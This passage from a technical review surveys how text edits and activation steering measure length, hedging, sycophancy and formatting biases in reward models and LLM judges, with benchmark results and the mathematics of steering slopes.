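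Researchers can also screen individual edits. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models to rely less on surface features, discards an edit if it is empty, is identical to the original or shares too few tokens with it. For some types of task it also requires the numbers to stay the same, and it sets a stricter overlap threshold for mathematics and code, where a small change can make an answer wrong. These checks catch damaged content but miss edits that fail to change the attribute. In the vowel test, the rewriter was supposed to stop a review from beginning with a vowel, but it changed "Up until" to "Until". The first rewrite still begins with a vowel in two of the ten examples that Reber and colleagues print for this test. Such failures pull the estimated effect towards zero, so researchers should measure the attribute again after every edit.

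### Edits that no policy would write

An edit that changes only the intended attribute can still produce unrealistic text. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic edits may not cover the ways biases appear in natural text. One of their sycophantic answers praises the user's "insightful question" and marvels at how perfectly exercise suits human health. A grader's scores for text that the base policy never produces are a poor guide to best-of-N selection, but they may matter more in reward training, where the policy can move towards text that was once rare.

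Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use a policy trained on human preferences to generate good answers that a reward model scores too low. At each step, they choose among the policy's most probable next tokens to try to lower the reward. They then check the answers for readability and use two LLM judges to assess whether each answer is still good. Their method found such errors more effectively than random edits or edits aimed at a named attribute. But the answers differ from the originals in many ways at once, so the method finds reward model errors without measuring how much any one attribute contributes.

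To measure an attribute's effect, it is probably better to lightly edit the policy's own answers and calculate each edited answer's probability under the policy. The researcher can then report the effect separately for probable and improbable edits.

### Attributes that cannot change alone

Some attributes, such as length, are hard to change without changing quality. In an example of a length edit from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the original sentence says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions lower cortisol levels. A reward model that scores it higher may be rewarding the added information rather than its length. According to research cited by Lamparth and colleagues, reward rises with length when the extra tokens carry real information.

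This is partly a disagreement about which effect to measure. Reber and colleagues want everything except the attribute to stay fixed, so the longer answer should say nothing new. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) defines the ideal counterfactual as one in which the attribute changes along with anything that change would cause. If longer answers naturally contain more information, that information counts as part of the effect. The strict definition is better for deciding whether a reward model has a spurious preference for length, but the broader one may be better for forecasting, since a policy that learns to write more will usually add some content.

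One way to deal with the problem is to edit only answers whose correctness a researcher can verify, as Fein and colleagues did with maths solutions. Another is to ask people to judge the edited pairs, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. They collected three judgements on each of 100 pairs per attribute and compared the majority's choice with the reward model's. If people also prefer the longer version, the extra text was probably useful. This method works for advice and essays as well as mathematics, although people can have the same bias as the reward model.

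### More than two doses

RATE treats every attribute as present or absent, so it doesn't account for how much a rewrite changes the length. One ELI5 answer in Reber and colleagues' examples has about 70 words. The first rewrite lengthens it to about 120, and the second, meant to make it short again, cuts it to about 55. The single- and double-rewrite estimates are therefore based on different changes in length as well as different styles. Here they have opposite signs, at +0.013 and −0.011.

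Comparing only two versions of a text also cannot show whether an attribute's effect on reward changes across its range. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that, in a reward model with no length correction, the relation between reward and length flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens. Lengthening a response from 30 words to 60 might therefore reveal a clear bias, while lengthening one from 200 to 400 might reveal hardly any.

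Graded edits can show how the reward changes as an attribute gets stronger. Fein and colleagues append a statement of low, medium or high confidence to the same answer. For length, a rewriter could produce versions of 50, 100, 200 and 400 words, and comparing these only with each other would mean that both texts in each comparison have the rewriter's style. Repeating the same instruction is a less reliable way to vary an attribute's strength. Li and colleagues found that the gains shrank after the second pass, which could mean either that the reviewers had stopped responding to the edits or that the rewriter had little left to change.

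Hedging is harder to quantify than length because it has no natural unit. Most readers would agree that "I'm not entirely sure" is more hedged than "I think", but not on how much more. Steering lets the researcher set the steering strength as a number, although equal steps along a concept direction don't necessarily produce equal changes in how hedged the text seems to readers.

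## What text edits show about length, sycophancy, hedging and formatting

Researchers have used text edits to test reward models and LLM judges for all four biases. The effects differ in both size and direction between graders.

Fein and colleagues tested the same five reward models for three of the biases, which makes the results easy to compare. The oldest, released by the OpenAssistant project in 2023, builds on DeBERTa, a language model that reads text but does not generate it. Another comes from Allen AI and builds on Llama-3.1-8B. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the other three on the same 26 million comparisons but started from different language models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

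### Length

The length test uses the maths problems described earlier, each with a concise correct solution, an incorrect one of similar length and a padded correct one. Fein and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times and picked one correct and one incorrect attempt. They then asked the same model to rewrite the correct attempt at two to three times the length, explaining each step more fully but keeping the answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

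| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution padded | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa has the familiar bias towards length. Its accuracy is no better than chance when the two solutions are about equally long, so its 83.7% on padded solutions reflects their length rather than skill at arithmetic. It would probably score a padded wrong solution above a concise correct one just as often, although the test includes no padded wrong solutions.

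The four newer models have the opposite bias. Allen AI's model picks the correct solution about four times in five when it is concise, but little more than half the time when it is padded. A short wrong solution therefore often beats a long correct one. Few people would want 477 words on a grade-school problem, so a small penalty for padding is reasonable, but models should penalize wrong answers more.

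Fein and colleagues think the newer models overcorrect because their developers curated the training data to remove the preference for length. This is plausible but untested. Liu, Zeng and colleagues describe a curation process that mainly checks which answer is better, in which annotators look up facts with search engines and run code. Annotators who work this carefully might dislike padding. The edit could also contribute, because only the padded solution was rewritten. But the same rewrites raised DeBERTa's accuracy by 34 points, so they can't have lowered the solutions' scores from every reward model.

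Bharadwaj and colleagues found the usual preference for longer answers in four reward models from an earlier generation, all trained on an older Skywork dataset. They tested the models using questions from Chatbot Arena and RATE's double rewrites. On average, the models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while the majority of human raters preferred it in only 33.7%.

The human figure matters because 50% is not always the right benchmark. The same reward models preferred answers with added jargon much more often than people did, in 47.5% of pairs compared with 20.9%, although 47.5% alone would suggest a slight preference against jargon.

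The human raters often disagreed, though. Bharadwaj and colleagues' agreement rates imply that all three raters made the same choice on only about 16% of the length pairs, versus 57% of the vagueness pairs. When raters split, a reward model that disagrees with the majority on one pair has not clearly made a mistake, so the average over 100 pairs is more informative.

LLM judges also differ in whether they favor longer or shorter answers. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude's score is a difference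 of only six pairs, so it may be due to chance.

Soumik also tested 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a complete answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges usually preferred the complete version, with accuracy between 88% and 100%. A judge may prefer the longer answer in this test because it is complete, so the expanded pairs are the better test of length bias.

### Hedging

For hedging, Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to short answers and checked whether the scores followed the proper order, from highest to lowest: plain correct, hedged correct, hedged incorrect, plain incorrect. They used four sets of questions: GSM8K-MC (multiple-choice maths problems), MMLU (exam questions on 57 subjects), PlausibleQA (factual questions with plausible wrong answers) and BigBench (mixed reasoning tasks).

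The table shows how often a hedged correct answer scored above a plain incorrect one, which should happen nearly every time. The last column shows how much the hedge lowered accuracy, averaged over the four sets.

| Reward model | GSM8K-MC | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench | Average fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 32.0% | 46.0% | 40.1% | 42.3% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 25.4% | 30.9% | 24.4% | 31.7% | 30.6 |
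| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 47.1% | 55.6% | 62.8% | 46.7% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 35.1% | 56.8% | 77.7% | 38.6% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 26.5% | 46.3% | 66.8% | 43.0% | 27.1 |

Across the five models, hedging the correct answer lowers accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. In 15 of the 20 model and question set combinations, the unhedged wrong answer outscores the hedged correct one more often than the reverse. A policy that selects answers by these scores would therefore often score higher by stating a wrong answer flatly than by giving the right one with a caveat.

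The models also generally failed to rank wrong answers in the expected order. On GSM8K-MC, the four newer models scored the hedged wrong answer above the plain wrong one in only 0.7% to 5.6% of cases. The one clear exception was Allen AI's model on PlausibleQA, which scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time.

The hedge makes an answer slightly longer, but length can't explain much of the penalty. Lengthening a solution by about 300 words lowered Skywork-Llama-8B's score by 7.5 points, while adding a hedge of a few words to an answer lowered it by 27.1 points.

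A reward model should penalize hedging less when it cannot identify the right answer. To test this, Fein and colleagues separated the questions each model ranked correctly without hedging from those it ranked incorrectly. On GSM8K-MC, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain correct answer above the hedged one in 100% of cases in both groups. Allen AI's model came closer to the desired behavior on PlausibleQA, where it scored the plain version higher for 84.6% of the questions it had ranked correctly and 23.5% of those it had ranked incorrectly.

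Fein and colleagues also replaced the hedge with a label of low, medium or high confidence, and tested whether models scored higher confidence labels higher on questions they could answer. The Spearman correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, the highest of the five models, and about zero for DeBERTa. Skywork-Llama-8B had penalised the hedging phrase whether or not it could answer the question, so that penalty may be partly a reaction to the phrase.

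Training data can change how a reward model responds to hedging even when nobody intends it. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of how reward models learn harmful preferences, includes a harmless control dataset that was not about hedging, but whose preferred answers happened to be longer and more hedged. Training the study's base reward model on this dataset raised the correlation between the difference in hedging and the difference in score from 0.07 to 0.26. These correlations come from unedited pairs, so other features may contribute.

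Vagueness is distinct from hedging, although both can make an answer harder to contradict. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to research questions to mention many topics without giving details. Their reward models scored the vague version higher in about 61% of pairs, and their scores contradicted the human majority on more than half. Reward models may therefore penalise an open admission of uncertainty while rewarding answers that avoid specifics. The researchers rated these pairs themselves because the questions needed expert knowledge.

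### Sycophancy

Researchers can test for sycophancy with text edits either by changing what the user says and keeping the answers the same, or by making the answer itself more agreeable.

Fein and colleagues added "I think the answer is", followed by a suggested answer, to the user's question and checked whether the reward model favored that answer. They kept only questions that the model got right without a suggestion, so the ideal rate of agreement is 0% for wrong suggestions and 100% for right ones.

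| Reward model | Agreement with wrong suggestions | Agreement with right suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

Even the best model agreed with nearly a quarter of wrong suggestions on questions it could answer alone. The two Qwen-based models have the same training data, but the smaller one agreed with wrong suggestions almost twice as often.

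DeBERTa dropped the right answer in about 40% of cases where the user endorsed it, which is odd because the endorsement gives a grader no reason to switch. It probably got many of these questions right by luck, so any change to the prompt could alter its choice. Some of its 63.3% agreement with wrong suggestions may come from the same instability rather than deference to the user. Adding a neutral sentence, such as "I have not tried this question yet", would help separate the two.

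Allen AI's model is easier to interpret because it follows the user more than the other newer models do, whether the user is right or wrong. On questions it got wrong unaided, a correct suggestion moved it to the right answer between 70% and 96% of the time, depending on the question set. The range for Skywork-Llama-8B was 27% to 50%. Following the user is useful when the user is right but harmful when the user is mistaken, which may be why Fein and colleagues could not remove the harmful agreement from the models' activations without losing some of the useful agreement.

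The rates also depend on the task. Allen AI's model agreed with 75.6% of wrong suggestions on GSM8K-MC but only 26.5% on PlausibleQA. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the figures were 51.0% and 11.7%. A single sycophancy score for a reward model therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions.

Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the answer instead, rewriting it to validate the user's view. They generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" People preferred the sycophantic version about 50% of the time and reward models slightly less often, while three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred it about 75% to 85% of the time.

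The reward models and people preferred agreement at similar overall rates, but they chose differently on 40.6% of individual pairs. If both had chosen at random, they would have differed on about half. A reward model can therefore match people's average preference for agreement while rewarding it in different answers.

Making an answer more agreeable can also make it longer, and a grader may respond to both changes. According to research cited by Lamparth and colleagues, answers that exploit a reward model's preference for length and answers that exploit its preference for agreement look almost the same in the model's activations, and a detector trained on one kind also works on the other. Researchers who edit answers for sycophancy should therefore check how much the word count changes.

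A judge told to discourage sycophancy may still reward it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that adds up weighted scores for named behaviours. The researchers instructed Gemma, an open model from Google, to follow the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, then fitted the weights to Gemma's preferences. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight for sycophancy was positive. When the researchers required the weights of undesirable behaviours to be zero or negative, the reward model became less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

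### Formatting

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models put correctness above formatting and detail. It has about 1,300 prompts covering chat, maths, code and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a version made wrong by changing "superposition" to "entanglement". Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

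Every answer in the benchmark comes in three styles: a concise summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with markdown formatting. The researchers compare each version of the correct answer with each version of the incorrect one, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. The styles match in three of these, the correct answer has the richer style in another three, and the incorrect answer has it in the last three. A grader that ignores style would be equally accurate in all three groups.

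The table first gives results for two graders from the original study, then Liu, Zeng and colleagues' measurements of the three Skywork models that Fein and colleagues tested.

| Grader | Correct answer richer | Same style | Incorrect answer richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
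| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The 2024 Skywork model had the highest average accuracy in the original study, but it did worse than guessing when the incorrect answer had the richer style. In maths, its accuracy in those cases was only 28.4%. The newest Skywork model does much better, although it still favours the richer style. SOLAR, a chat model whose scores come from the probabilities it gives to answers, favours the plainer style.

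RM-Bench's overall scores cannot separate the effects of length and formatting. Correct answers to the safety prompts average 385 tokens with markdown and 172 in plain text, and the markdown symbols alone are unlikely to explain this difference. The concise versions are also summaries, so they may leave out useful information. RM-Bench therefore measures a preference for detailed, formatted answers.

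Liu, Yao and colleagues also compared benchmark scores with the behaviour of policies trained using the reward models. They tested four reward models with different training data. Those that did better on chat prompts where the incorrect answer had the richer style produced policies whose ratings depended less on style. Across tasks in maths, code and safety, the correlation between benchmark scores and policy performance was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for the older RewardBench. This is only suggestive (p = 0.07) because there were so few reward models.

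Soumik isolated formatting more cleanly by giving LLM judges the same content in markdown and in plain prose. The bias score, which is positive when the judge prefers markdown, was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Without ties, +0.76 would mean the judge chose markdown in 88% of pairs. The order of the answers had almost no effect. When Soumik asked the judges to reason step by step before deciding, the score fell to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

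Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown in 57% of them on average. GPT-4o preferred it in 53% of the same pairs, and the other four judges in 73% to 97%. With only two people and 30 pairs, the difference from the human average is convincing for the judges near 97% but not for those near 73%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues reached a different conclusion about lists. Their reward models preferred the more structured version of an answer in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred it about as often. Reward models and people disagreed about structure in 12.6% of pairs, less than for any other attribute. In the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers used a list, annotators had chosen the answer with the list 65.5% of the time.

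It is somewhat unclear how the researchers made these pairs. The second rewrite should remove the structure, but the instruction printed for it in the appendix is to remove agreement with the user. This is probably a copying error, since a preference as strong as 89.5% suggests that the two versions did differ in structure.

If so, the two studies may disagree because they used different questions and raters, or because a numbered list helps readers more than headings and bold type.

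### Opposite results for the same reward model

Graders differ from one another, and the three newer Skywork models also appear to have opposite biases in different tests. The table gives each model's Spearman correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2, its change in accuracy when Fein and colleagues padded a correct solution, and the advantage of the richer style in RM-Bench (accuracy when the correct answer has the richer style minus accuracy when the incorrect answer has it).

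| Reward model | Correlation with length | Effect of padding (points) | Advantage of richer style (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.27 | −7.5 | +10.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.30 | −13.9 | +21.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.47 | −11.8 | +35.5 |

The RewardBench 2 correlations and the RM-Bench results suggest that all three models give longer answers higher scores, while the padding test suggests that they give them lower scores. These results are compatible because longer answers differ from shorter ones in different ways in each test. On RewardBench 2, the longer answers may be better, or may belong to prompts that receive higher scores. In RM-Bench, the longer answer has more detail than a summary and often has markdown too. In the padding test, the longer answer mostly adds explanation to a solution that was already complete.

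The answers in the three tests may not resemble those a policy produces. When Fein and colleagues sampled 64 ordinary answers to each GSM8K question from a small Llama model, the average correlation between length and score within a question was close to zero for all three Skywork models. The answers varied in length for reasons other than deliberate padding, so the penalty could have little effect on their ranking.

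A developer who relies on the literature for the direction of a bias may therefore correct a bias that the reward model does not have. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned their reward models on new comparisons in which the answer with the suspected bias always lost. For length, this brought the reward models closer to people's preferences. For sycophancy, the reward models already chose the agreeable answer less often than people did, and the training lowered that rate by another 7.9 points. They then disagreed with people on 44.4% of pairs, up from 40.6%, although with only 100 pairs a change that small could be due to chance.

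## How a dose-response curve is made and what its slope means

Unlike a text edit, steering leaves the answer alone and changes the grader's activations. If $h$ is the activation vector at some layer and $v$ is a concept direction of length one, the steered vector is

$$h + a v$$

where $a$ is the dose. The rest of the network then runs as usual and produces a new score. Scoring the same answer at several doses gives a dose-response curve, and its slope near dose zero is the steering slope.

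The idea is older than reward models. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) for image classifiers. To find out whether stripes affect the label "zebra", they collected pictures of striped things and random pictures, and trained a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for the two sets. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary was their direction for stripes. They then calculated how fast the zebra output $f$ changes as the activations move in that direction:

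$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{f(h(x) + \epsilon v) - f(h(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla f(h(x)) \cdot v$$

If we replace the zebra output with a reward, $S$ is the steering slope for one answer. Kim and colleagues reported the fraction of zebra pictures for which $S$ was positive, which ignores the size of $S$. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version that averages $S$ instead, the direct counterpart of an average steering slope.

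### The procedure

Nadaf applies the method to reward models, using pairs of answers to the same prompt, one with the concept and one without. The direction is the scaled mean difference described earlier, computed by default from activations at the final token after the last layer. The procedure adds this direction at doses of −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2, records the change in score at each dose, and fits a straight line. Each of these choices can change the result.

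The pairs determine what the direction contains. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares three directions for a model that gives in when a user disputes its answer. The most effective came from replies that also voiced agreement or disagreement, for example by apologising for the mistake. Irrelevant differences between the examples can also contaminate a direction. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, amplified the features that best separated the two sets of examples before taking the mean difference. For sycophancy, this raised the share of outputs that steering changed from 18% to 24%, but with 50 test prompts, that is only three more outputs.

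The best layer for finding a concept may not be the best one for steering it. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) found that three kinds of sycophancy were easiest to tell apart at layer 18 of a Gemma-2 model, while interventions on them had the most effect at layers 22 to 26. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied the model's output matrix to the activations at each layer. The resulting measure predicted where steering would work, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. The equivalent for a reward model is to apply the reward head at each layer. When Nadaf did this on the Skywork model, the gap between preferred and rejected answers reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network.

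After the last layer, only steering the final token changes the reward, because the reward head uses only that token's activation. At earlier layers, researchers can steer only the final token or every token, as Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) did in *Playing Devil's Advocate*. The slope for steering every token is the sum of the slopes for the individual tokens, so a long answer may have a larger slope just because it has more tokens.

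The effect of a given dose depends on the model and the layer. Kelkar and colleagues needed doses of up to 5,000 on Gemma 2 27B but only up to 500 on Qwen 3 32B, whose activations were smaller at the steered layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore expresses the dose as a fraction of the activation's length, or norm. This makes doses easier to compare but doesn't guarantee equal effects. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the norm in one model rose from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24. The same coefficients therefore changed the activations about 2.5 times as much at layer 24, where the model's text became incoherent.

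Finally, researchers repeat the measurement on many answers, preferably the base policy's own, and average the slopes. The spread of the slopes is worth reporting along with the mean.

The same procedure works for an LLM judge. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) finds a direction in a judge's hidden state along which bias concentrates, and steers along it. When a judge answers with one of two letters, the difference between their log-probabilities can serve as the score. If the judge writes an explanation first, steering may change the explanation, and the verdict can then change abruptly from one dose to the next.

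### The slope after the last layer

Suppose first that the steered activations go straight into the reward head. The score is then

$$r(a) = w^\top(h + a v) + b = r(0) + a\, w^\top v$$

The curve is a straight line with slope $w^\top v$, where $w$ is the reward head and $v$ is the concept direction, a unit vector. The slope equals the length of $w$ times the cosine of the angle between the two. Anyone with the weights can calculate it without steering, so the experiment gives no information beyond the cosine. A given dose also changes every answer's score by the same amount, so it never changes which answer scores highest.

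Reward models built on Llama or Qwen normalise the vector first. RMS normalisation divides it by its root mean square, which is $\lVert h \rVert / \sqrt{d}$ for a vector of $d$ numbers, and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Let $u$ be the reward head's weights after multiplying each one by its gain. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

$$r(a) = \sqrt{d}\; \frac{u^\top h + a\, u^\top v}{\sqrt{\lVert h \rVert^2 + 2a\, v^\top h + a^2}} + b$$

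Differentiating at $a = 0$ gives the steering slope:

$$r'(0) = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\lVert h \rVert} \left( u^\top v - \frac{(u^\top h)(v^\top h)}{\lVert h \rVert^2} \right)$$

The second term in the brackets removes the part of $v$ that points along $h$, because moving in that direction only lengthens the vector and normalisation undoes it. The slope now depends on $h$, so it differs between answers, but it can still be calculated from stored activations without steering. Nadaf's six slopes for the Skywork model are all between 2.8 and 3 times the concept's cosine with the reward head, as the formula predicts if the second term is small and the gains are fairly even.

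At large doses, $v$ outweighs $h$ and the score levels off at $\sqrt{d}\,u^\top v + b$. This limit doesn't contain $h$, so a large enough dose gives every answer nearly the same score. The curve has at most one turning point, so the score may overshoot this level and come back.

In a small example, each activation has four numbers, with $h = (6, 8, 0, 0)$, $v = (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0)$, $u = (1, 0, 2, 0)$ and $b = 0$. The norm of $h$ is 10, $u^\top h$ is 6, $u^\top v$ is 2.2 and $v^\top h$ is 3.6. The unsteered score is 2 × 6/10 = 1.2, and the slope is 0.2 × (2.2 − 0.216), or about 0.397.

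| Dose | Score | Straight line with the slope at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 1.91 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 3.40 | 5.17 |
| 100 | 4.35 | 40.88 |

The straight line is accurate for doses much smaller than the norm of 10 but useless at 100, where the score has nearly reached its limit of 4.4.

### Why small doses give straight lines

Nadaf's curves for the Skywork model are almost perfectly straight between −2 and 2, which Nadaf takes as a strong sign that the model represents the concept as a linear direction. However, any smooth function looks straight over a short enough distance. By Taylor's theorem,

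$$r(a) = r(0) + a\, r'(0) + \tfrac{1}{2} a^2 r''(c)$$

for some $c$ between 0 and $a$. Halving the dose halves the linear term but cuts the last term to about a quarter. In the example, curvature reduces the change in score at dose 1 by about 5%. If $h$ were ten times as long, it would reduce it by only about 0.5%.

For activations with norms of 75 to 188, like those in *Look Before You Steer*, a dose of 2 is between 1% and 3% of the norm. At doses this small, a random direction would also give a nearly straight line, though probably a flatter one. A straight line therefore shows that the slope summarizes the curve well at those doses, but it is little evidence about how the model represents the concept.

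Rounding error can distort measurements made with very small doses. Nadaf ran the models in bfloat16, a number format with limited precision. A dose of 0.5 spread evenly over 4,096 entries changes each by about 0.008, the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values in the range 1 to 2. Averaging over many answers reduces the error, and calculating the derivative directly avoids the need for small doses.

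### Steering at an earlier layer

At an earlier layer, the slope also depends on how the rest of the network responds. Each later layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the added vector $av$ remains in the stream while the later outputs change. If $h_L$ is the final token's vector after the last layer, then

$$h_L(a) = h_L(0) + a v + R(a)$$

where $R(a)$ is the total change in what the later layers add. The slope formula still holds with $h_L(0)$ in place of $h$ and $v + R'(0)$ in place of $v$. A concept direction can be perpendicular to $u$ and still have a large slope, because a later layer reads it and writes something that the reward head does respond to.

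Suppose an early direction represents agreement with the user, and a later layer lowers the score when agreement comes with a false claim. The slope would then be negative on prompts where the user is wrong and might be near zero elsewhere. Steering at the early layer can show this difference, but the direction's cosine with the reward head can't, because it is the same for every prompt.

Nadaf found other evidence that direct contributions to the score are a poor guide to causal effects. In the Skywork model, the last few MLPs contributed most to the score, but replacing their outputs had little effect, while replacing the outputs of early layers had a large effect. This test used only one pair of answers for each type of quality.

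Normalisation between layers can also weaken steering. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that steering worked less well at layers 23 and 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B than at neighbouring layers. Adding the vector just after the next layer's normalisation step, rather than before it, largely restored the effect.

The curve should still flatten eventually. Later layers receive normalised inputs, so their outputs can't grow without limit, and $av$ dominates at very large doses. Before that, the curve can bend more than once as different parts of the network respond.

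### The natural dose

Slopes are hard to compare across concepts because a dose of 1 might be a large change in hedging but a tiny change in length. One solution is to measure how far a real text edit moves the activations along the concept direction:

$$a^* = v^\top (h_{\text{edited}} - h_{\text{original}})$$

Call this distance the natural dose. It provides a way to compare steering with text edits:

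$$\text{edit effect} = r'(0)\, a^* + \text{remainder}$$

The name and this use of the distance are proposed here and are not established practice, but they draw on earlier results. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a formula for copying one direction of an activation from one input to another, which adds exactly this multiple of $v$. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that when an activation change is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, as long as the changes are small enough to ignore curvature. It also shows that copying the whole final vector reproduces the full change in output, since the output depends on nothing else. After the last layer of a reward model, the remainder therefore comes from the edit's movement in other directions and from curvature.

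Suppose two edits both make the answer in the numerical example more agreeable. The first moves its activations by (2, −1, 1, 0) and the second by (4, 2, −0.5, 0). Both have a natural dose of 2.

| Contribution to the score | First edit | Second edit |
|---|---|---|
| Slope × natural dose | +0.79 | +0.79 |
| Movement in other directions | −0.04 | −0.67 |
| Curvature | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| Edit effect | +0.67 | +0.07 |

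Steering predicts the effect of the first edit fairly well. It doesn't predict the effect of the second, which changes other things the reward model penalises. These changes could be side effects of the rewrite, or they could normally accompany agreement. We can't tell which from the split, but it shows how much of the edit's effect the concept direction doesn't explain.

The error from curvature is easier to reduce. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate the gradient halfway between the two activations rather than at the original activation. For the first edit, this predicts a total effect of 0.676, and the true value is 0.673.

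For the pairs used to build the direction, the average natural dose is the length of the mean difference before scaling. In the two-number example from the introduction to concept directions, that length was 5. Without normalisation, multiplying it by the slope gives exactly the average edit effect on those pairs:

$$(w^\top v)\, \lVert \bar\Delta \rVert = w^\top \bar\Delta$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the mean difference. Steering after the last layer then repeats what scoring the pairs would have shown. It becomes a real test when the direction comes from one set of pairs and the natural doses come from edits to other answers, preferably the base policy's own. If the edits use RATE's double rewrite, both activations should come from rewritten versions, so that the rewriter's style cancels here too.

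At an earlier layer, the remainder also includes every effect that reaches the score through other tokens. It could easily be larger than the part that steering predicts.

### What steering changes

Steering changes the grader's representation of an answer but not the text, so a plain answer steered towards hedging still contains no hedge. If researchers steer only the final token, the activations for the other tokens also stay the same. The slope estimates how the score would change if the grader represented the same text as more hedged. This helps show what the grader responds to, but a policy can raise its reward only by writing different text.

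Length is the hardest concept to test this way. A direction built from long and short answers may capture the reward model's internal estimate of length, along with detail, repetition or completeness. Steering along this direction adds no tokens, whereas the extra tokens in a longer answer take up positions, attract attention and carry content, all of which can affect the score. Steering an early layer at the final token misses most of these effects. Steering after the last layer acts after all of them have occurred, but represents only the part that lies along the chosen direction. A near-zero slope for length is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has no length bias.

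For sycophancy, researchers should calculate separate slopes for prompts with correct and incorrect user claims, just as they do with text edits.

### Controls

A slope needs a baseline because pushing the activations in any direction may change the score. Kelkar and colleagues compared each steering vector with ten random vectors of equal length at the same dose. Some models are sensitive to almost any push. On Qwen 3 32B, for example, random vectors lowered agreement with the user on average.

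After the last layer of a reward model, the random baseline is easy to calculate. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the reward head has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. But this control is easy to pass, because differences between real texts are far from random. As a stricter control, Kim and colleagues retrained their concept directions, typically 500 times, with different random pictures as the negative examples, and kept only those that gave consistent results. For a reward model, researchers could repeatedly shuffle which answer in each pair counts as having the concept, rebuilding the direction each time.

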